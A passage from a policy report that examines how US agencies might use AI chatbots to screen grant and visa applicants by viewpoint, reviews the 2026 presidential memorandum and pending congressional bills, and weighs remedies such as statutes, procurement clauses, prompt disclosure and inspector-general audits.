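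An official can satisfy most of the companies' current rules on human oversight by glancing at the model's answers. A stricter rule would require him to read each application before seeing the model's label, then give reasons in his own words. Fox and Cavanaugh could hardly have done this for more than a thousand applications in three weeks. But a patient official could follow the rule and still punish people for their opinions, and his written reasons might make the decision look better than it was.

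Anthropic could add grants to the list of decisions for which customers must disclose their use of AI, and require agencies to disclose the question they asked. A scholar who received Fox's question with her letter would have had most of what she needed for her case. An agency that wants to hide a screen would presumably ignore the condition, so developers could also report how many governments have tailored contracts and which restrictions those contracts lift.

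A contract could let an independent auditor with the right clearance inspect a sample of an agency's prompts. Of these conditions, only an audit could reveal a screen on a classified network, where the developer sees nothing. According to Rosen, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon places OpenAI's own security-cleared engineers inside the department and keeps the models in the cloud. Those engineers might notice a screen, but secrecy rules could stop them from telling anyone outside, and their employer would have a valuable contract to protect. An auditor whom the developer did not employ would have less reason to stay quiet. The agency would have to agree to the audit in the contract, because GSA's new clause limits suppliers' access to government data.

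### Presidential and congressional action in 2026

Besides its rule against vendor limits, Trump's June memorandum bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI "to censor free speech", embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The agencies it covers include the Pentagon, the intelligence services and others that serve a "national security role". That description could fit the State Department and Homeland Security when they vet visa holders, and the memorandum is addressed to both, but it would not fit the humanities endowment.

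The rule is hard to rely on. Agency heads are responsible for following it, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The memorandum also does not define censorship, so an official could argue that refusing a visa is not censorship. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

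The memorandum also replaced a stricter rule. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, explains that his bill's ban on profiling people for using their constitutional rights comes from the Biden-era national security memorandum on AI. Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June, three days before Schiff introduced the bill. National security agencies had therefore been under something close to a ban on screening individuals by viewpoint, and a new president removed it on his own authority.

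A developer that tried to stop an agency from censoring could violate the memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The law firm Crowell's alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) also describes it as attempting to make AI companies comply with the administration's policies. The text leaves developers a little more room, because it targets the power to block, disable or alter a system, and a promise in a contract gives a developer no such power on a classified network. A refusal trained into the model is easier to describe as a way of preventing use.

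By March, Senate Democrats had settled on the defence bill as the place for limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Congress passes that bill every year, so a provision in it is much more likely to become law than a separate bill. Three senators nevertheless introduced their own bills.

The AI Guardrails Act, proposed by Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). Responsible Statecraft quotes its protection for "individuals or groups in the United States", which should cover a foreign student on a campus, unlike the term about "U.S. persons" in OpenAI's contract. But according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the bill forbids monitoring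 without an individual legal basis, so the Pentagon could still monitor someone if it had one.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a broader ban on mass domestic surveillance in June, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026). Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other senator had joined her when she announced it, and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill.

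Schiff's HALO Act is the only one of the three known to mention people's opinions directly. Its bans would also apply to other agencies that receive the Pentagon's data, so they would cover immigration officials if military analysts shared an AI product with them. However, a list of exceptions near the end exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the prohibited-uses section. This exception is probably meant for things like unarmed drones, but Pentagon lawyers could argue that it also covers an AI agent that reads posts on its own, which would defeat much of the purpose of the bans.

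The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence bill on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that its AI section largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and concentrates on human control of weapons. The section is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic proposals. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft. Slotkin had told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that controversial AI limits could not have reached the basic text, which may be why the section has less detail on surveillance.

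| Measure | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | Restrict the Pentagon's domestic monitoring with AI | Introduced 17 March; no progress by May |
| Gillibrand's bill (S. 4656) | Ban mass domestic surveillance by the Pentagon with AI | Sent to committee 2 June |
| HALO Act (S. 4697) | Ban profiling for protected speech alone, and inferring political identity | Sent to committee 8 June |
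| Senate defence bill | Regulate autonomous weapons, with weaker limits on surveillance | Approved in committee 10 June |
| House defence bill | Tell the Pentagon to update its own rules | Passed by the House in July |

*GOP Rep. Called Israeli–U.S. Defense Tech Integration “Dangerous”* (Campbell, 2026) covered the House vote. The full Senate had not passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. A week later, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to add strong limits to the final bill. House and Senate leaders were expected to publish that bill within days of 4 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). None of the three separate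 bills appears to have left committee.

Even if Congress passed all of these bills, they would regulate only the Pentagon and, under the HALO Act, agencies that use its data. They would not stop a civilian agency from screening its own grants or a consular officer from using the State Department's own chatbot.

Laws already in force do little more. The defence act for 2026 requires intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" and fairness of their AI systems, as Lawfare explains. The act also states that its section on testing AI does not authorize intelligence officials to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint", according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). That provision concerns the model's viewpoint, so officials could use a neutral model to identify other people's viewpoints without violating it.

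### What better public rules would look like

A statute is the only remedy that could bind every agency, whether it rents a model or runs an open-weight one on its own computers. Congress could use much the same test as the repaired clause and apply it when an official creates the label, so that nobody would have to wait for a cancellation. It could also remove obstacles people have faced in court by letting them sue over a secret label, setting a minimum payment so that they need not prove a financial loss, and naming a court that can restore a grant. But a president who wanted viewpoint screening could veto the bill, and a later Congress could repeal the law, though that is much harder than replacing a memorandum.

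A statute could also protect developers. Duffy wants Congress to make clear that powers designed to keep out foreign adversaries can't be used as political punishment for American companies. Such a law would make it less risky for a developer to keep its ban, and agencies would still be free to buy elsewhere, as even Anthropic accepted.

**A procurement rule** would be quicker. GSA wrote, revised and adopted its AI clause in about seven months, and it could add a promise by the buying agency not to use the product for viewpoint screening. The promise would apply through every integrator and reseller, so a developer would no longer have to bargain for it alone. It wouldn't cover models that agencies download themselves. The same administration would write the rule and decide whether to enforce it, and GSA's March draft shows that procurement rules can also forbid a developer to refuse.

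Disclosure would help most with proof. The law could require an agency to save the prompt, the model's name and the output whenever a model helps decide who gets a benefit, and to put them in the official record of the decision. Under this rule, the government's first record in the humanities case would have had to include Fox's question. A general list of the agency's AI systems wouldn't have helped, since Fox needed only a chatbot and a spreadsheet. Officials could object that applicants would learn to avoid the flagged words. That is a fair concern in a merit review, and the agency could release the prompt after making its decisions. Security agencies have a better claim to secrecy, but they could still show the records to a judge or an inspector.

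**Inspectors general** investigate federal agencies from the inside and can demand internal records without waiting for someone to sue, so they are well suited to checking labels before anyone is harmed. They could sample an agency's prompts and run the kind of bias audit that the repaired clause allows. But they can only recommend changes, and they depend on the president they are supposed to oversee. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in his first week back in office, before Fox had sent any grants to ChatGPT.
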